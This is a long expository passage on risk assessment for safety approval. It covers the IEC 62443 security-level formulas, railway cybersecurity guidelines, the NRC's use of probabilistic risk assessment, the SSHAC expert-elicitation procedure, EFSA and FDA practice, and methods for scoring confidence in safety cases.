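### What went wrong with multiplying the grades?

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Engineers divide a system into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which connect the zones. They give each one a security level (SL) according to the attackers it should resist:

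- SL 1 covers casual or unintended misuse.
- SL 2 covers attackers with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation.
- SL 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and knowledge of industrial control systems.
- SL 4 covers attackers with similar skills but extensive resources and high motivation.

Another part of the series lists the protective measures required at each level. As with a safety integrity level, an engineer who has met all the requirements still doesn't know how often the protection will fail.

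In August 2015 a draft of part 3-2 proposed a formula for choosing the level. Assessors would grade likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the grades to get a risk score, R. The drafters set 4 as the tolerable score, without giving a reason, and calculated the level as

SL = min{4, ⌊R/4 − 1/4⌋}

The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, and the level can't exceed 4.

| Likelihood | Impact | R | R/4 − 1/4 | Level |
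|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote (1) | Critical (5) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikely (2) | Major (4) | 8 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Likely (4) | Major (4) | 16 | 3.75 | 3 |
| Likely (4) | Critical (5) | 20 | 4.75 | 4 |

The grades are only ranks. "Major" is worse than "moderate", but nobody has said how much worse. Braband points out that the grades could just as well be the letters A to E, and asks what B × C would then mean and why anyone should multiply the grades instead of adding them.

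The choice of formula affects the result. Suppose each step on either scale stands for a factor of ten. An attack with "remote" likelihood and "critical" impact is then a hundred times less likely than one with "possible" likelihood and "moderate" impact, but a hundred times worse, so the expected harm is the same. The draft formula scores the first attack 5 (level 1) and the second 9 (level 2), whereas adding the grades would give 6 for both. Addition works when every step stands for the same factor, as on the earlier German scale for suspected defects, but the sample matrix defined its grades only in words.

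The formula would have been unsuitable for safety approval even with better arithmetic. For an attack with critical impact, R is five times the likelihood grade, and the formula gives levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 for the five grades. The required protection therefore depends almost entirely on the likelihood grade, which is the hardest number to defend. An applicant could go from the strictest level to the weakest by persuading an assessor to change "likely" to "remote".

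Braband found other problems:

- Elsewhere in the series, the levels describe types of attacker. The draft treated them as amounts of risk reduction and did not explain the connection.
- A level should have seven components, for matters such as user identification, data confidentiality and the availability of resources. The formula produced a single number, and the draft did not explain how to get from one to the other.
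- A score of 4 or less gave level 0, which means no security requirements at all. A safety system always has to cope with operator errors and foreseeable misuse, so level 0 makes little sense for it.

The draft failed its vote, and the committee had to start again. Braband thinks it failed mainly because it fit poorly with the rest of the series and had theoretical flaws.

### Choosing which attackers to resist

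Under the German standard, DKE 0831-104, assessors first decide whether a zone or conduit is exposed to malicious attack. If it isn't, they assign security level (SL) 1. Otherwise, they grade the resources and know-how of each realistic attacker from 2 to 4 and read a provisional SL from a table. If there are several attackers, the highest level applies.

| Know-how | Low resources (2) | Medium resources (3) | Extended resources (4) |
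|---|---|---|---|
| Common (2) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| System-specific (3) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Extended (4) | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Resources count for slightly more than know-how because an attacker with plenty of money can buy skills. The assessors don't grade motivation separately, since it depends on where the attack can start and how easily investigators could trace it. They lower the provisional level by one if at least one of these is true:

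- The attacker has to be on site.
- Investigators could trace the attacker and collect enough evidence to identify them.
- The attack would have little or no effect on safety.

Meeting two or three of the conditions doesn't lower the level any more than meeting one. This avoids some double counting, because an attacker who has to visit the site is also easier to trace. Subtracting 1 from a rank only means moving to the next grade down, so the rule doesn't assume that the steps between grades are equal.

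The *Security Guideline* (2023) by EUG, EULYNX, RCA and OCORA, railway groups that develop common signalling requirements, grades seven types of attacker on the same scales. Government attackers, terrorist organisations and competing suppliers reach level 4, while criminal organisations, activists, hackers and insiders reach level 3.

Suppose assessors are rating a signalling cabinet on a small regional line. The operator and the authority decide that none of the three level 4 attacker types is a realistic threat there, so the provisional level is 3. The cabinet has no outside connection, so an attacker would have to break into it, which lowers the final level to 2. If the operator later connects it to a network for remote maintenance, and a remote attacker would be hard to trace, the level goes back to 3. If the operator and the authority had counted government attackers as realistic, the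 final level would have been 3 without the network connection and 4 with it.

The cabinet needs level 2 for only five of the seven components. The German method keeps data confidentiality and resource availability at level 1 because they matter little for safety, and gives the other five a single shared level. This leaves four possible combinations for a signalling system, compared with 78,125 if each component could have any level from 0 to 4.

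Someone still has to judge which attackers are realistic. According to the 2023 guideline, state attackers might be excluded for a small line outside the critical infrastructure because nobody expects them to target it. This is a subjective probability expressed in words. But under the German method, as Braband describes it, the operator and the safety authority decide together which attackers the system must resist, so, as with assurance levels, an applicant gains nothing by being more optimistic than its competitors. The authority can also check part of the reasoning, such as whether the cabinet has no outside connection.

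The guideline requires users to re-check their exclusions periodically, or to be ready to deal with an excluded attacker in reasonable time. The level changes when a new type of attacker becomes realistic or the system becomes easier to reach. The operator still has to repair a new vulnerability, but it doesn't change the level by itself.

### Does this overlook some ways of attacking?

Braband acknowledges the criticism that the German method concentrates too much on what attackers are capable of, without working through all the scenarios or every aspect of security. For example, the 2023 guideline says insiders need separate treatment, because some security measures don't work against people who can easily get access. A method that focuses on collisions may also miss a theft of customer data, which would hurt the company without endangering a train.

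Braband proposes a combined method. The assessors first set the security level according to the attackers. They then check the result by assessing every threat scenario with an agreed risk matrix, as a business would. The safety-related scenarios should come out as tolerable. If one doesn't, either the assessors misjudged the level, or the scenario is another kind of risk, such as a loss of reputation after a data breach, and needs extra requirements unrelated to safety.

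This check uses likelihood grades, but they no longer set the level. The check is still only as reliable as the grades, because assessors who call every attack unlikely will not find a problem. Braband accepts any matrix, as long as there is a clear procedure for acting on the results.

Ladkin would examine each scenario without grading its likelihood. The assessor would determine how far a vulnerability has progressed towards an attack: whether anyone knows about it, whether an exploit exists, whether there is a way to get the exploit into the system, and whether someone has already put it there. The assessor would then combine this with the severity of the accident that could follow. An authority can look up some facts about the vulnerability, such as whether someone has published an exploit, but it can't look up an exploit that an attacker has kept secret.

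### How do the current standards treat likelihood?

Most of the standards and guidelines that followed use likelihood grades. According to the contents list from ISA, the American automation society behind the series, the published version of IEC 62443-3-2 includes a step called "Determine unmitigated likelihood", meaning the likelihood before any protective measures. In the introduction, ISA says every organisation that owns or operates a control system has a different tolerance for risk.

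In ISAGCA's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment According to ISA/IEC 62443-3-2*, Patrick O'Brien, a safety and security engineer, explains how to apply the standard. A quick first assessment sets the likelihood of attack to one and considers only the worst consequences. A more detailed assessment then has to consider likelihood, but there are no well-maintained incident records to estimate it from, and experts disagree about what to do. Some keep the likelihood at one and rank the risks by severity alone. Others estimate it cautiously from the skill and access an attack would need.

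Setting the likelihood of attack to one avoids arguments over its value, but may leave little difference between risks to rank. EU-Rail's *Initial Risk Assessment* (2026), from the EU's railway research partnership, grades only the worst-case impact of a successful attack. It covers nine parts of a generic signalling architecture, including signalling components, access control and backups. Eight get the top grade, "very high", for at least one kind of impact, and the ninth, the time service, gets "high".

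European railways also have their own specification, TS 50701. The first edition, CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2021), includes a likelihood assessment even in the initial stage. The 2023 edition also includes assessing impact and likelihood and deriving security levels, according to iTeh Standards' *Railway applications*. CENELEC wanted to separate safety approval from cybersecurity acceptance as much as possible, because the two have different life cycles. Security staff may have to install a patch soon after someone finds a vulnerability, whereas a safety approval is supposed to last much longer.

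The railway groups behind the 2023 guideline have moved in the same direction. In 2023 they derived an initial level from the impact of an attack, lowered it by one if nobody could attack remotely, and capped it according to the strongest attacker they had not excluded. EUG, EULYNX and OCORA's *ERORAT Guideline* (2025) still mentions attacker types in its overview, but its detailed instructions use likelihood instead. Experts grade a system's exposure and vulnerability from 1 to 3, which together give a likelihood from 1 to 5. The risk is

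likelihood + impact − 1

and a table converts the risk into a security level. The experts grade impact with letters, from D to A, so someone has to turn the letters into numbers before adding them. Whether this is justified depends on what the steps stand for. The definitions are in a spreadsheet that only member organisations can get, which makes them hard for outsiders to check. The guideline calls the German option of adjusting levels for factors such as accessibility "very useful", but says the standard is not widely used because it is only a national pre-standard.

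Another European method, X2Rail-5, assesses the attacker, as the German method does, but uses the assessment to estimate likelihood. The estimate is based on the type of threat, the attacker's capability, intent and targeting, and scores for how easily someone could exploit a vulnerability. *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Virtually Coupled Train Sets* (2025) applies the method to trains that run close together without a physical coupling.

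In January 2026, security experts from industry and railway operators applied the ERORAT method to EU-Rail's generic architecture. According to EU-Rail's *Detailed Risk Assessment* (2026), the planned protective measures reduce the risk from "very high" to "medium", which counts as acceptable. EU-Rail's accompanying spreadsheet, *Matrix of the Detailed Risk Assessment* (2026), gives the target as "low". The two documents may be compatible, because ERORAT lets assessors accept a risk one grade above the target if they give reasons, such as technical limits or cost.

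EU-Rail wants many projects to reuse this assessment as part of a reference system, much as the European safety rules let an applicant compare its system with an existing one. A railway that did so would use the experts' grades of likelihood instead of making its own. If the experts underestimated one kind of attack, every project that reused their work could have the same weakness. EU-Rail plans to update the assessment in its next release and leaves newly discovered vulnerabilities to a separate process.

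An international railway standard, IEC 63452, will build on TS 50701. Benoliel (2023) gave July 2025 as its planned publication date. In March 2026, EU-Rail expected the final text at the end of 2026 (*Release Note Cybersecurity Specification V1.1*, 2026). The European edition is listed for publication on 15 February 2027.

The draft *Railway applications* (IEC and CENELEC, 2025) lists in its contents the same three routes as European safety law: a code of practice, a reference system or an explicit risk evaluation. A railway that can use one of the first two may not need to make its own estimate of likelihood. The draft also gives four example methods for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, all of which include a likelihood assessment.

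Under the draft, the risk assessment ends when the "asset owner", the organisation responsible for the railway system, approves it. Likelihood grades are easier to use here because the organisation that accepts them can also choose how much risk to tolerate. But passengers bear much of that risk, as they do with faulty signalling.

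## On what conditions have regulators accepted expert probabilities?

Some safety regulators accept probabilities based on expert judgement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used them for about fifty years, although it publicly disowned the main result of its first big study.

### A total that nobody could rely on

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began a study of how likely reactor accidents were and how much harm they would do. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, led sixty scientists on the study with $3 million in funding, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. Few reactors had run for long, so the analysts had to supplement failure records with judgement. The NRC published the final *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975. Its press release put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion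 per year.

Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, and in 1977 the NRC asked a group led by Harold Lewis, a University of California professor, to review it. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It blamed a lack of data, the difficulty of estimating how often one cause disables several components, and some questionable statistics. It also found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some sound criticisms, and that reviewers had struggled to follow their reasoning.

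The NRC accepted these findings in a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said that it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. In the same statement, it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in regulation. It reconciled the two by telling its staff what they could use the numbers for:

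- They could use PRA to rank possible accidents by importance, as long as the accidents were similar enough for the comparison to survive a lack of data.
- They could not use it to estimate the actual failure probability of a subsystem without adequate data. They also had to quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis.
- They could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or requirements, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.
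- If they compared nuclear risk with other risks, they had to show how uncertain the study's overall results were.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation. The *Reactor Safety Study* had found that small leaks and human errors contributed heavily to the risk, while regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. PRA gained respect as a way to find dangers after the accident, but a single accident was little evidence of whether the study's estimate of the total risk was right.

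The NRC's next major study, *Severe Accident Risks*, usually known as NUREG-1150, appeared in 1990 and covered five plants. Reviewers had criticised the way a 1987 draft used expert opinion. For the final version, the analysts recruited panels of specialists, trained them to state probabilities, asked them to write down their reasons, and gave each expert equal weight. They also reported ranges for estimates such as the core damage frequency, which is how often an accident would badly damage the reactor's fuel. For accidents that start inside the Surry plant in Virginia, the average estimate was about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and the 90% range ran from about 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The analysts thought the average could easily be several times too high or too low, which an official could not have learned from the average alone.

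### One input among several

In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using PRA in all its regulatory work, as far as the methods and data allow, to complement its traditional requirements. NRC staff described this as current policy in March 2026, when they answered public comments on a new rule.

Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, the operator of an existing plant can use a PRA to support a request to change the terms of its licence. The request has to satisfy five principles. The change must comply with the regulations, unless the operator asks for an exemption. It must keep several independent layers of protection and leave sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small, and the operator must monitor the effects of the change.

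Only the requirement that any increase in risk be small needs a probability. The NRC normally regards an increase in core damage frequency of less than 10⁻⁶ per year as very small. It will consider an increase of between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per year if the plant's total frequency is below 10⁻⁴ per year, and it does not normally consider larger increases.

Suppose an operator wants permission to keep a backup generator out of service for longer during repairs. Its PRA shows the core damage frequency rising from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.05 × 10⁻⁵ per year, an increase of 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the analysts underestimated both the total and the increase by a factor of three, the true increase would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the total about 9 × 10⁻⁵, and the NRC could still consider the request. If they underestimated by a factor of ten, the total would be about 3 × 10⁻⁴, and the request would fall outside the guidelines. The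 PRA therefore only needs to be roughly correct. If it is badly wrong, the layers of protection and the safety margins still provide some safety.

The result an operator hopes for can also influence its PRA. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, recall that the NRC once required every US nuclear plant to look for weaknesses that could lead to severe accidents. The NRC set no official target for core damage frequency, but most plants reported figures comfortably below the target they thought it had in mind. The plants may have been that safe, but Youngblood and Dezfuli point out that analysts with limited resources put less effort into a model once its answer looks good enough.

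They work for a US national laboratory and for NASA, and both support PRA, but they consider it too simplistic to declare a system safe by comparing a PRA's result with a threshold. In their view, a small failure probability taken from a database is a claim about engineering, because it assumes that the people who build and maintain the new component will be at least as careful as those who looked after the old ones. They think even someone deciding only for themselves should check this assumption, but that checking it matters more when the decision affects other people. The company with the ticketing backup could therefore use the same data as a safety applicant and reasonably examine the data less closely.

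### What do the newest nuclear rules ask?

In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued Part 53, which it called the first new framework for licensing reactors in decades (NRC 2026). Part 53 is optional and took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as largely complementary under the older rules but central under Part 53, where it affects how applicants classify equipment and plan for emergencies.

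Even so, an applicant doesn't have to produce a PRA. eCFR's *Analysis requirements* allows a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination of the two. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an advocacy group, had asked for this kind of choice and cited a 2024 law requiring the NRC to use alternatives to PRA. In *Part 53*, the Breakthrough Institute, another advocacy group, welcomes the change as making the rule more usable. So at least part of the industry wanted to rely less on a full set of probabilities.

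Whichever method applicants choose, they must combine it with other accepted engineering methods and update it at least every five years. They must also analyse certain serious accidents without relying on those accidents being unlikely. In these "deterministic" analyses, the applicant assumes that the accident has begun and follows it until the plant is stable. The applicant may count only on safety-related equipment and on human actions that the rules cover, and must show by a cautious calculation that the plant stays within the safety limits. Probabilities help to choose which accidents to analyse, so an expert who wrongly dismisses one as too unlikely can still do harm by keeping it out of the analysis.

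The NRC has since proposed a much broader revision of its older rules, which runs to 553 pages (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Operators can already make some changes to a plant without asking the NRC first, provided that certain risks do not rise more than minimally. Under the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, they could use quantitative risk results to show this. A company's own probabilities would then help to determine whether the NRC examines a change before the company makes it, much as a railway's own judgement determines whether a change is significant.

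### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

Nuclear plants must withstand earthquakes, but in the eastern United States strong ones are so rare that experts have to rely heavily on judgement. They divide the region into zones and estimate how often earthquakes of different sizes happen in each. They then choose a model of how strongly the ground will shake at a given distance. The yearly frequency of shaking stronger than some level a is

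λ(a) = Σ νᵢ × Pᵢ(a)

Here νᵢ is the number of earthquakes per year in zone i, and Pᵢ(a) is the probability that one of them shakes the site more strongly than a. Suppose a nearby zone has one earthquake every 1,000 years on average, each with a 5% chance of shaking the site more strongly than a, and a distant zone has one every 100 years, each with a 0.1% chance. The total rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 1 × 10⁻⁵, or 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year. An expert who draws the zones differently or prefers another model of shaking gets a different result.

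In the 1980s two groups made such estimates for plants in the eastern and central states. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) worked for the power companies. The analysts behind NUREG-1150 tried both sets of estimates in the same model of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania:

| Core damage frequency from earthquakes, per year | Livermore | EPRI | Ratio |
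|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 |
| Mean | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 25 |

The industry-funded study produced the lower figures, but that does not prove bias. Much of the gap came from how Livermore combined its experts' opinions. One of its five specialists on ground shaking favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others did, and this one opinion greatly raised the mean.

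Suppose four experts put the yearly frequency of dangerous shaking at 10⁻⁵ and a fifth puts it at 10⁻³. The median is 10⁻⁵, but the mean is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, almost all of it from the fifth expert's estimate. Dropping that estimate would reduce the mean by a factor of about 20, while keeping it would in effect let one person decide how strong the plant must be. The authority has no earthquake records that could show who is right.

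Livermore later went back to its experts, questioned them more carefully, and got results closer to EPRI's.

### How SSHAC organises disagreement

The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI asked the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find a better procedure. Robert Budnitz, who had served in Lewis's review group, chaired the committee, and Apostolakis was a member. The committee concluded in its 1997 report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, that the two studies had differed more because of their procedures than because of their seismology.

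The committee did not want experts to vote or to agree on a number. It wanted a study to represent the whole range of views that informed specialists would hold if they had all examined the evidence. To achieve this, it separated several roles that experts often mix up:

- A resource expert presents data or knowledge of a particular subject.
- A proponent argues for one model.
- An evaluator weighs all the models impartially, including any that the evaluator personally invented.
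- An integrator builds the final probability distribution and takes responsibility for it.
- Peer reviewers check both the technical work and whether everyone followed the procedure.

The committee defined four levels of study. At Level 1, a small team reviews the literature, and at Level 2 it also asks specialists for their views. At Level 3, the team brings proponents and resource experts together at workshops. At Level 4, several evaluators each produce their own distributions, and a facilitator leads the process and combines the results. The higher levels cost more and suit controversial questions with serious consequences, such as the earthquake risk at a nuclear plant.

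A typical Level 3 study has three workshops. At the first, the participants identify the questions that affect the result most and the data available to answer them. At the second, proponents defend their models and question each other's. The evaluators then build a preliminary model, weight each alternative, and calculate the hazard. At the third workshop, the evaluators see which of their choices affected the result most and have to defend them. They then revise the model and write down the reasons for the weights. The peer reviewers follow the work from the start, so they can object while there is still time to change it, and give a written verdict at the end.

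In the example with five experts, the fifth would have to defend the estimate of 10⁻³ against the other four. The evaluators might then decide that the model behind it deserved a weight of 2% instead of 20%. The mean would fall from 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ to about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Two-thirds of it would still come from the extreme model, but the authority could read why that model received its weight.

The weights in a SSHAC study come from argument, not from experts' scores on calibration questions as in Cooke's method. Such a study can therefore show that the experts considered the known alternatives fairly, but not that their probabilities are accurate.

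Careful procedure doesn't always end the argument either. Swiss nuclear operators paid for a Level 4 study, completed in 2004, that found a considerably higher earthquake hazard than earlier work had. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at one of the plants, published a critique of its method and results in 2005, and the operators later funded another study. The operators had an interest in a lower figure, but the critique could still have been right. Because the reasoning behind the 2004 study was documented, other specialists could examine the dispute on its merits.

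The NRC adopted the procedure. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it told US plants to reassess their earthquake hazards, and plants in the central and eastern states used a new regional model from a Level 3 study.

### Food safety experts who work for the authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) endorses subjective probability more openly than the NRC does. In its 2018 *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, it tells its experts to express their overall uncertainty about a conclusion as a probability where they can. It treats this probability as the experts' judgement, even when it is partly based on data and statistics.

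EFSA requires a well-defined question, meaning one whose answer someone could in principle find out. For example, experts can give a probability that more than 1% of children eat more of a pesticide than a stated daily amount. A probability that the pesticide is "a concern" would not be useful, because two experts may disagree about what that means. To make the task easier, EFSA offers a scale of named probability ranges, in which "likely" means 66–90%, "very likely" means 90–95%, and "almost certain" means 99–100%. An expert who can't choose a single number can choose one or more of these ranges.

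If the experts cannot put a probability on part of the uncertainty, they have to describe that part separately and say that they can't tell how much it matters. They should not use a word such as "unlikely" for it, because that would suggest a probability. This deals with one complaint about qualitative judgements, that vague words hide disagreement.

EFSA uses explicit probabilities less in its most routine work. When it assesses many similar products, it follows standard procedures with built-in safety margins, which its experts have already judged cautious enough for normal cases. The experts then only need to check each product for anything unusual. This is similar to using assurance levels for software.

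The experts who give the probabilities sit on EFSA's panels or advise them, and must declare their interests. A company that wants approval supplies studies, but not the probabilities that EFSA reports. EFSA gives its conclusion and the uncertainty about it to the European Commission and national governments, which decide whether to allow the product and how much doubt to tolerate. EFSA's practice therefore shows that an authority can use subjective probabilities, but gives little support to an applicant who wants an authority to accept their own.

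### The applicant's prior in a medical trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets applicants supply a prior under strict conditions. In 2010 it published *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials*. A manufacturer that has slightly changed a device can combine the results of earlier trials with those of a new one, and may then need fewer new patients.

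Suppose an earlier version of an implant worked in 80 of 100 patients, and the new version works in 60 of 100. The new trial alone gives a success rate of 60%. If the manufacturer counts both trials fully, the combined rate is 140/200, or 70%. If the FDA thinks the versions differ enough that the old trial should count only a quarter as much, the old trial contributes 20 successes in 25 patients, and the combined rate is 80/125, or 64%. A manufacturer that needed to show at least 65% would fail with the old trial at quarter weight but succeed with it at half weight (100/150, or about 67%), so it has a strong reason to argue that the versions are very similar.

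The FDA deals with this incentive in several ways. It prefers priors based on data from other studies, because it can evaluate them most easily. A manufacturer may propose one based on expert opinion, but the FDA warns that this could delay or endanger approval if its advisers disagree with the experts. The manufacturer should discuss the prior with the FDA and settle it before the trial starts, so that nobody can choose it to suit the results.

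The FDA also checks how probable the prior makes the claim before the trial starts, and recommends that this probability be lower than the level needed for success. Suppose a trial succeeds if it ends with a probability of at least 97.5% that the device works. If the manufacturer's prior probability were already 98%, the device would meet that threshold before any patient was treated.

Manufacturers usually have to simulate the trial as well. They assume the device doesn't work well enough, generate thousands of artificial trials, and count how many would lead to approval. If 20% would, the prior or the success criterion is too generous. The simulation tests a method based on belief by how often it would wrongly approve a device. The FDA may tolerate a somewhat higher error rate when the prior information is good, because a strict limit would remove much of the benefit of using that information.

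In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods in trials of drugs and biological products, such as vaccines. The guidance would extend the approach to many more applicants, who would also have to justify their priors.

The FDA can allow priors because a trial produces enough data to correct a moderately wrong one. In the implant example, even giving the old trial full weight changed the result by only 10 percentage points. An aircraft maker that claims a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour cannot run a trial that would correct a mistaken prior nearly as much.

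### Can anyone score a whole safety case?

The NRC and EFSA ask experts about particular events or quantities, such as an earthquake or how much of a chemical people eat. Some researchers have instead tried to calculate how confident an authority should be in an entire safety case. An assessor scores each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the scores step by step into a measure of confidence that the system is safe.

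Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve such methods for NASA and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. To avoid the objection that they had misused a method, they usually took an example its inventors had published and changed only a few inputs.

In one example, a safety case has good evidence for all 21 hazards it covers, and the method scores the claim that the system is safe at 0.801 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence about one hazard with a result that strongly suggested engineers had not eliminated it. The score fell only to 0.765, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed it. When they described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.079.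 An applicant could therefore hide a serious problem by dividing the hazards it had controlled into many small ones.

Another method gave 89.5% confidence in a system's safety when the assessor was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence in the list to 0.1%, and the method still gave 86.4%. But if engineers have almost certainly missed some hazards, eliminating the ones they found does little to show that the system is safe.

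A third method scored a hazard log partly on whether different people had written and checked it, and whether there was information about their competence. Two engineers well known to be incompetent could get top marks, because any information about their competence counted, even if it showed they were incompetent.

Graydon and Holloway accept that a method can fail in a few odd cases and still work well in ordinary ones, but they think its inventors have to prove this, and they found little evidence. One team tested its method on 31 master's students and used the same data to set up the method and to check it. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, which shows only that they liked it. Most of the inventors also didn't say what score would be high enough for approval, so an authority without a rule for using the score wouldn't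 know whether to accept a system that gets 80%.

### Logic first, numbers second

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that most of these failures come from using one calculation to judge both whether an argument makes sense and how strong it is. Such a calculation can give a high score to an argument that makes no sense.

In their approach, assessors first look for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn the argument, and resolve them or show that the remaining risk is negligible. They then check that each claim follows from the claims below it, and calculate confidence only if the argument passes. This confidence is openly a subjective probability, preferably one the assessors have agreed on.

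The calculation depends on how the claims support each other. In an earlier version, Bloomfield and Rushby multiplied the probabilities of all the claims, so twenty independent claims with 99% confidence each gave only about 82%, and a longer argument nearly always scored worse than a short one. If two claims cover separate parts of a problem, the method now takes a weighted average. If testing and mathematical analysis are two ways of looking for the same mistakes, the analysis can raise the confidence that testing provides. The method then multiplies the result by the confidence in any condition that that step of the argument depends on.

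In the hazard list example, the assessor had 90% confidence that engineers had eliminated the listed hazards. If the assessor also had 85% confidence that the list was complete, the new method would give 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%. If that second confidence were only 0.1%, the method would give 0.09%, but the assessor would already have rejected the argument because nobody could accept the list as complete.

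The reply works less well for the case with many hazards. If 19 equally important claims have 99% confidence each and one has 5%, the simple average is still about 94%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their formulas aren't very sensitive to one weak claim among many, and they rely on assessors to notice it at the logical stage. Assessors would probably notice a claim at 5%. But they may disagree about one at 70%, and their decision to accept or reject it then matters more than anything in the later calculation.

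Graydon and Holloway also showed that dividing one strong claim into ten could raise the average score from 72.5% to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived. They argue that a tenth of a test campaign gives less confidence than the whole, so honest assessors would give the parts lower scores. But an applicant who wanted a higher average might leave those scores unchanged.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using scores to find weak places in an argument, compare arguments, and decide where a less dangerous system needs less evidence. They do not ask an authority to approve a system because its score exceeds some limit. The uses they recommend are close to what the NRC allowed its staff to do with PRA in 1979. Bloomfield and Rushby hope the method will prove valuable in practice, but Graydon and Holloway had asked for more, including evidence that different assessors would get similar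 results and that systems with higher scores had fewer accidents.

Researchers at two universities and DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, propose assessing claims without numbers. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) let assessors call a claim true or false only if strong knowledge supports that verdict, and uncertain otherwise. To count as strong, the evidence must point consistently in one direction, have an uncontroversial interpretation, and come from suitable methods. It must also either come from a trusted source with no conflict of interest or be verified by an independent party, so an applicant's confidence in its own product would not qualify.

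Each step in the argument also needs a justification. If the justification is false or uncertain, the step's conclusion is uncertain, however good the rest of the evidence is. Hafver and colleagues consider a tool that finds cracks in photographs as well as human experts do. The claim that the tool can match a physical inspection remains uncertain until someone establishes whether experts find more cracks when they can examine the structure up close.

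Hafver and colleagues think nobody should accept an argument while any such uncertainty remains. Their rule keeps assessors from overlooking one bad claim among nineteen good ones, but it treats trivial and serious doubts alike. Assessors can avoid some deadlocks by treating a claim as an assumption, if someone can enforce it or detect when it stops being true. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

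### What did acceptance require?

The nuclear, food and medical regulators work with very different amounts of data, but they have accepted expert probabilities on similar conditions:

- **A specific question.** The experts estimate something definite, such as the frequency of a certain strength of shaking, and not whether a system is "safe".
- **Written reasons and a range.** Lewis's group objected to understated uncertainty and untraceable reasoning, and the later procedures require experts to show both.
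- **A check by people other than the applicant.** Peer reviewers do this in a SSHAC study, EFSA uses its own panels, and FDA staff examine a manufacturer's prior.
- **Rules that limit the choice of numbers.** The FDA wants the prior settled before the trial, and SSHAC evaluators have to consider models they dislike.
- **Other grounds for the decision.** The NRC keeps its layers of protection and safety margins, and the FDA still requires a trial.

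The importance of each condition varies from one setting to another. For example, an operator can prepare its own PRA, while EFSA's experts make their own judgements about a company's product. Data can correct a mistaken prior in a medical trial but hardly at all in a study of rare earthquakes, so there the regulator relies much more on the procedure and the reviewers.

An applicant who is 99% sure that its signalling software contains no dangerous mistake could meet several of these conditions by defining "dangerous mistake", explaining its reasons and letting independent experts challenge them. The experts might estimate the probability at 90%, or give a range from 70% to 99%. Under rules like the NRC's, the authority could use that result to decide where to ask for more testing or a second layer of protection, but it would still need other grounds for approving the system.

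## What happens when the system to be approved uses machine learning?

An engineer who is 99% sure of ordinary signalling software has no count of failures to support that figure. Software built by machine learning seems to provide such a count. Its developers collect examples, such as photographs labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. They then run the program on a test set, which contains examples it was not trained on, and count the mistakes. If it gets 10 out of 10,000 wrong, its error rate is 0.1%, or 10⁻³, and an authority can repeat the count.

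Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that this is still not the failure rate that safety rules require. Most of them work for companies that could apply for approval, such as Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF. Their white paper covers only software that finishes learning before it enters service.

### From errors per image to failures per hour

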